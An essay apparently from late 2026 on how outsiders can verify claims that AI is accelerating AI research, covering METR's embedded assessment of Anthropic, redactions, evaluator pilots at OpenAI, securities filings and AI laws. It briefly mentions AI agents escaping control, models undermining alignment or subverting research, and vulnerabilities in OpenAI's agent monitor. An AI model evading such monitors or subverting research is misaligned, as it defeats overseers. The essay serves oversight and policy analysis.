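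An intermediate measure describes a stage between the researchers' work and the finished model's test scores. A common example is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and can show an improvement in pretraining before benchmarks do. Companies don't always keep such data secret. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI released figures in November for the perplexity of its models over time.

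Estimates of algorithmic progress would show how fast Anthropic's compute multipliers are growing. Outsiders could use these estimates to replace one of the most important guesses in their economic models. They could also check whether methods had begun to improve two or three times as fast, as they must have under those models if AI caused the doubling.

Details about bottlenecks and forecasts matter most for judging what will happen next. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public can't see which bottlenecks it considered. A shortage of chips for experiments might already have been slowing the work, or Anthropic might have found a way around it, and a government would need to respond quite differently in each case.

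Anthropic could remove any non-public information without METR's consent. METR kept the right to disclose any removal and whether the findings depended on the missing material, which at least lets readers see where the gaps are. METR says the table or the text describes every important redaction.

Anthropic made the redactions because the information could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, defended them on X. Brinsa, citing the Associated Press, reports that McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but said the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up.

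This reason is serious because a full explanation of what made Anthropic faster would also help its competitors, and anyone worried about a race between AI companies should not want Anthropic to publish it. The difference in subject probably explains why redactions were a much bigger problem here than in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risk that AI agents inside four companies escape control. In that report, METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

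But this reason applies more to some evidence than to the rest. A description of a new training method would help a competitor directly, but the competitor would learn very little about how to make methods improve faster from a statement that they now improve 2.5 times as fast as in 2024. Anthropic alone decided what to redact, and METR concluded that the public has to rely on the company's judgement more than would be ideal. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

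Readers who can't see the evidence depend heavily on the wording of the conclusion, which gets simpler as others repeat it. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's own conclusion was about well-specified tasks, and METR considered the link to broader abilities uncertain.

### Comparing the public and private versions

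METR's access also let it compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The public version said "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version was less certain and included an indicator that implied a factor of 1.97.

No one can measure nearly precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the 1.97 was about as uncertain as METR's later estimate of 1.9, the chance that the true figure was at least 2 was about 46%. Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would reduce that chance, but hardly enough to make "not yet" a fair summary. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

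The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's private best guess of just under two, so a reviewer who checked only the number would have let it pass. To catch this kind of problem, a reviewer has to compare the confidence expressed in the public and private versions as well as their conclusions.

METR has not always been asked to review whether a company was right to withhold evidence. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied substantially on non-public evidence, but METR did not review whether leaving it out was justified.

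METR also published the comparison of the August versions late, on 5 November, about three months after the period the report covered. It agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, so the wording probably did no great harm this time. But if the pace of progress has doubled, three months now bring as much improvement as six months used to. METR could have raised the problem before publication if Anthropic had asked it to approve the public wording of each important number.

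### Who sets the terms

Outside evaluators used to accept much tighter control over what they published. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before it came out, which in effect gave the company a veto.

Anthropic gave up its veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis in the arrangement it announced on 15 October 2026. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff now have company hardware, office space and almost as much freedom to use internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. During the acceleration assessment it could remove anything non-public, so the next such report may show how much difference the new terms make.

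Anthropic also says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. It is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and has begun talks with more, including Hugging Face. These evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November by reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good partners and deserves credit for starting, but agrees that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

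Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares the pilot's terms with those of METR's acceleration assessment.

| | METR at Anthropic, August to October | Transluce at OpenAI, from December |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks | Six weeks |
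| Subject | How much AI speeds up AI research | How well OpenAI's tests detect bad behaviour such as deception |
| Control of methods and conclusions | METR | Transluce has editorial control of its report |
| Who can refuse data | Anthropic | OpenAI, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined |
| Payment | None, but free tokens | None, but OpenAI covers compute, devices and workspace |
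| Use of internal models | None | At least one |
| Results on internal models | Published in part | Transluce may not publish them |
| Right to disclose redactions | Yes | Yes, if they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Transluce has better terms in some respects. Unlike METR's team, its staff can run their own tests on an internal model. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the unredacted report, so at least one body outside OpenAI's management can compare it with the redacted version.

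Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Screening is reasonable for people who will handle secrets, but OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a critic. Transluce could reduce this risk by reporting how many people OpenAI rejected and the reasons it gave.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

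None of this is likely to show how fast OpenAI's research is going. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the programme as covering alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Even if an assessor looked into acceleration, terms like Transluce's would bar it from publishing results on internal models. At Anthropic, results on internal models made a lasting acceleration look more likely than a single jump. So Anthropic is the only company that has let outsiders study its acceleration in depth, and nobody outside OpenAI can make the same comparison there.

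### How close this comes to an audit

People often call this work auditing, a word that covers very different amounts of checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and with limited access. At higher levels, they get more access and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, they verify claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

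METR's assessment probably belongs around level 2. It went well beyond testing one model, since METR saw sensitive records from across the company and questioned the people who made them. But it ended after eleven weeks, Anthropic could refuse requests, and METR relied on scores and records that Anthropic supplied. METR said after its 2025 review that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game them. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did so in 2026, but METR's methods were not designed to rule this out.

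Shareholders don't see the working papers behind a financial audit, so redactions alone don't make METR's work weaker than an audit. Shareholders can rely on an auditor's short opinion partly because auditors follow detailed rules and can be sued for careless work. In many countries, official inspectors also check samples of auditors' files, but nobody inspects METR's files in this way.

Accounting rules also limit how far two competent auditors can disagree about a company's profit, but there are no such rules for measuring acceleration. METR's estimate varied widely with its analytical choices, and METR said that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. In her September essay on evidence about risk, Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature while there are no settled methods. She was writing about loss of control. Acceleration is somewhat easier to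 assess, because Anthropic has at least defined a threshold for it.

Auditors also get evidence from outside the company. For example, they may ask its bank to confirm its balance instead of relying on the company's own statement. An AI company that rents its chips could let assessors ask the cloud provider how much computing power the company had used. This would confirm the total, but the provider would often not know whether a job was a training run, an experiment or a service for customers.

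METR has a clear advantage over financial auditors because it isn't paid by the companies it assesses. But it depends on those companies for access, and one that disliked its conclusions could choose a different evaluator next time. Listed companies are required to have audits, and shareholders would notice if the audits stopped, but no comparable rule requires an AI company to keep inviting METR.

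Anthropic prefers to compare its METR team with bank examiners, some of whom work permanently inside the largest banks. Like those examiners, the team has daily contact with staff and records. But METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and lacks the examiners' legal powers to demand documents and order a bank to change its practices.

Bank examination is also a poor model for informing the public, since examiners normally keep their findings secret. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Most depositors could not have known this until the Federal Reserve disclosed the number the following month in a review of the failure. Secret findings can work if the examiner has the power to act on them. METR has no such power, so its main influence comes from what it can tell people outside the company.

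Standards for evaluators' working conditions are starting to appear. Transluce will document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A common format should make it easier to compare how much access each company grants, but it won't standardize how assessors measure acceleration or ensure that they reach the same answer.

### Making the next assessment easier to check

The easiest improvement would be for Anthropic to give a second team the same data and interview notes, and withhold METR's conclusions until that team had reached its own. If both teams credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration, readers would have much more reason to believe the figure. If one team said 80% and the other 30%, readers would know that the figure depended mainly on who was judging.

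Such disagreements are common even with simpler questions. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. A second assessment of Anthropic as large as the first would take another half a year of one person's work. The bigger drawback for the company would be that a few more people would know its secrets.

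Assessors and companies could also agree on the measures before anyone sees the data. They would decide which models count, which date separates the old pace from the new, and how to treat a sudden jump. METR could then apply the same rules every six months. Both METR and the company would have much less room to choose an analysis after seeing the result.

The same agreement could specify what the company will publish. Ratios would reveal less than raw figures. Anthropic could state how many times faster its training compute, experiment compute, research staff and compute multipliers grew in the past year than in the year before, without disclosing their sizes. Outsiders could put those four ratios into an economic model to see whether the share of the speedup credited to AI is plausible.

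Assessors who can search a company's records themselves could find evidence that nobody thought to hand over, such as failed training runs or an internal model missing from the company's list. They should also be able to run their own tests on internal models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities when they spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its AI agents. They would probably have found fewer by reading OpenAI's description of the system.

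Much of what Anthropic redacted will lose its commercial value as methods change. The company could agree to release it after a year or so, except for anything still dangerous or valuable. METR could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full report now, so that anyone could confirm that the version released later was the original.

A year's delay would be too long for a government that has to act on the findings, but it would let outsiders judge how well METR had interpreted the evidence, and so how far to trust its next assessment. They could start with Anthropic's predictions for a future model, which METR saw. Once that model exists, anyone with the sealed predictions and the model's results can check how accurate the predictions were.

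## Statements that the law requires or can compel

METR sees Anthropic's records because the company allows it, but a law can force a company to disclose information it would rather keep private and punish it if that information is wrong. The most definite public statement about acceleration so far was made under a law unrelated to AI. To sell shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic had to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, describing its business and the main risks to it.

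### What securities law punishes

A company that exaggerates in a blog post usually risks little more than embarrassment. But if its registration statement is false about something important to investors when it takes effect, people who bought the shares can sue for their losses. They can also sue if an omission makes the statement misleading, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The directors and the banks selling the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they checked the statement with reasonable care. A wilful lie can bring up to five years in prison. Lawyers and bankers therefore normally ask for evidence for each important sentence.

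The law is more lenient with opinions and forecasts. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that an honest opinion in a registration statement isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it didn't believe the opinion, or if it left out facts about the basis for the opinion that investors would expect. Courts also tend to excuse a forecast that comes with specific warnings.

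SEC staff check whether a registration statement covers what it should and may send the company questions, but they don't verify its claims. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. Accountants audit a company's annual accounts but not its pages on risk. The SEC normally publishes its questions and the company's answers no sooner than 20 business days after a filing takes effect, so outsiders may learn as early as mid-December whether the SEC asked about AI speeding up Anthropic's research.

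### From "may" to "have"

Anthropic changed the wording on acceleration in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) twice in about two weeks, according to a comparison of the versions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In the version filed on 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. It also added that day that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). On 10 November the company said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current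 model as exceeding the threshold.

Securities law gives companies a reason to make such changes promptly. American courts have let investors sue companies, including Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023, for describing a risk as something that might happen when it already had. Once Anthropic had made its determination, leaving in "may imminently meet" would have risked such a suit. The dates therefore show when the company's official view changed, which could be well before or after its research sped up.

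The same law encourages companies to warn about almost everything, because leaving out a risk can lead to a lawsuit and including an unnecessary one rarely does. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk as it prepares for IPO* (2026), the warnings include an "existential risk to humanity". A "may" in those 90 pages is therefore weak evidence, while "have met" is stronger because it reports something the company did. Anthropic could be in serious trouble if it had made no such determination or didn't believe it, but in much less trouble if its forecast turned out too high.

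The sale also gave Anthropic a reason to say its research was speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan, since Anthropic told investors that without self-improvement it would lose to its rivals. He also thinks the company played down the danger. Investors could therefore find the acceleration attractive in one part of the filing and alarming in another.

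Anthropic gave no figure for the acceleration it expects. As Zinner points out, it also didn't name the future models it meant or say when it expects them to arrive. In the same filing, it reported third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion and about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

The financial figures may be more useful to outsiders than the sentence about the threshold. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on compute rented at short notice. This fits Tadepalli's suspicion that compute for experiments grew quickly. But revenue also rose 47% from the previous quarter, so Anthropic may have needed much of the extra compute for customers.

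One day before the November amendment, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it did not think the model had met the threshold but was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the card covers one model and the filing covers the company's expected progress. Anthropic relies on expectations because much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators", such as test scores, which show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished. This is sensible for a safety policy, but outsiders can't check the forecast until the models exist. Anthropic also redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's report.

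Two days after the amendment, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom, so without the share sale the public might have learned of the determination later. Listed companies have to keep updating investors, and Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* reports that OpenAI has confidentially filed for its own share sale, likely in 2027. Investors may then be able to compare the two companies' statements. However, forecasts in these regular updates get extra legal protection that Congress withheld from forecasts in first-time share sales.

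### Laws written for AI

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report on risk.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| Covers models used only inside the company | Yes, for catastrophic risk | Yes, much as in California | Mostly not |
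| What companies report | Summaries of risk from internal use, and serious incidents | Much the same | A safety framework, a report on each model, and serious incidents |
| To whom | State Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Who checks | Nobody routinely, but the attorney general can sue | The new office oversees companies, and the attorney general can sue | The AI Office can demand documents and test models |

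SB 53 comes closest to requiring reports about internal models. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using these models internally, normally every three months. But the law defines catastrophic risk by its harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Faster research alone doesn't count, so a company could leave any figure for acceleration out of its summary. The public can't request these summaries. Companies may also redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must keep the full version for five years, which preserves it for an investigator.

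SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic's August statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", would be hard to punish under this rule because the company's private best guess was below two. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter.

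These duties do not cover Anthropic's acceleration threshold, which is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) calls that policy voluntary. The company wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53, so breaking a promise in the policy would not by itself break the California law.

New York's law largely copies California's text, but it gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious incident and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. The state's new office can also write rules, and its staff could learn over time which questions about internal research are worth asking.

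The EU has the strongest powers but applies them mainly to models that companies place on the European market. Its AI Act exempts a model used only for internal processes if those processes aren't essential for providing a product to others. A regulator might argue that a model doing much of the research for the next product is essential to that product, but this is unsettled. Companies that sign the Code of Practice, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, must consider whether a model could automate AI research and estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. They send this information to the AI Office, not to the public. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 is about $1 billion.

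Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that transparency alone is no longer enough. The company wants federal law to require regular risk reports and to have at least one independent evaluator publish a review of them. It lists automated AI research among the four risks the law should address.

### What employees can report

A researcher who knows that a company's published figure is misleading can sometimes take the evidence to the authorities. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, to the attorney general, to federal authorities or inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report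 what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. An engineer who merely thinks that research is moving much faster than the public knows may have no breach to report.

Because of the share sale, someone who believes that Anthropic misled investors about its threshold can also report it to the SEC, which may pay informants 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting to the SEC. In August 2026, the European Union extended its whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the AI Act. Anthropic also has a policy against retaliation towards staff who report that it has broken its scaling policy.

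None of this gives outsiders a regular supply of data. Whistleblowers come forward when they think something is wrong, and SB 53 doesn't protect them if they take their evidence to a journalist or METR.

### Bills, an accord and a subpoena

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would probably reveal about AI speeding up AI research.

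The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would reveal the most. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Enforcing such a limit would require measuring that growth, including in internal models. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years at the old rate.

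Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The government would probably learn a lot about the model itself, but the company might already have used it in research for months. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so what it revealed about acceleration would depend on what the new regulator chose to evaluate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls Anthropic's own leaked draft a variation on the FRONTIER Act and doubts that it would be better than no law, because it would override so much state law.

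In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive asks for a law that includes embedded evaluators and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He adds that the White House accord of September advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of it as "police yourselves". The accord gives outsiders no legal right to see anything, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding.

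Congress could get evidence sooner by using its existing subpoena power. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that it subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees. He thinks Congress should want the full METR report and everything else the company knows on the subject. A committee could demand the report from METR, or the underlying records from Anthropic. It would need a legislative purpose, and the pending bills would provide one. Neither a private confidentiality agreement nor a trade secret gives an automatic right to refuse. If a company refused, the House or Senate could vote to hold it in contempt, but the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute.

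The report covers only the period up to October. A later subpoena might produce better records because, according to Zinner, Anthropic's policy includes a plan to record all critical AI development activity once it reaches the threshold.

### Secrets, leaks and expertise

Companies object that such evidence contains trade secrets, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both recently published data they normally kept private. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to OpenAI's perplexity figures with Anthropic's curve for pretraining loss, which is essentially the same measure. He notes that labs rarely share this kind of data and that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning. The curves also can't show whether people or AI found the improvements. A law that required all companies to publish at the same time would remove much of the competitive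 disadvantage of going first.

Information given to governments can also leak. In 2016, hackers stole unpublished company results from the SEC's filing system, and traders profited from them. A stolen description of how Anthropic sped up its research could be worth far more. Members of Congress are largely immune from prosecution for what they reveal in official proceedings, so subpoenaed secrets might become public. An agency could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive records at the company and keeping only ratios calculated from them.

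Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. They think four of their metrics are suited to this:

- AI's part in high-stakes decisions
- incidents of AI subverting research
- how companies divide their compute
- compute's share of research spending

None of the four measures acceleration directly, so the government would also need capability scores for internal models.

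Industry-wide figures could hide what the public needs to know. If one of five companies doubles its pace and the other four stay the same, the average acceleration is only 1.2. The government could also publish the highest figure, or the number of companies above 1.5, without naming any company. With so few companies, rivals could probably guess which one had sped up, but they would learn little about how. Totals for compute would need more care, because if only three companies reported, two could pool their figures and subtract them from the total to find the third's.

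Some critics doubt that governments have the expertise to interpret such data. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks, so repeating it twice a year at five companies would take about 270 person-weeks a year, or roughly six full-time people. Hiring six people is feasible, but they would have to be unusually good, and most federal salaries are capped at around $200,000, far below what AI companies pay. They would also have to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement, a question Lorica raises about regulation. The government could instead pay an outside group such as METR to do the work and give it the legal power to demand records. METR would then no longer depend on the companies for access, though it would depend on the government for money.
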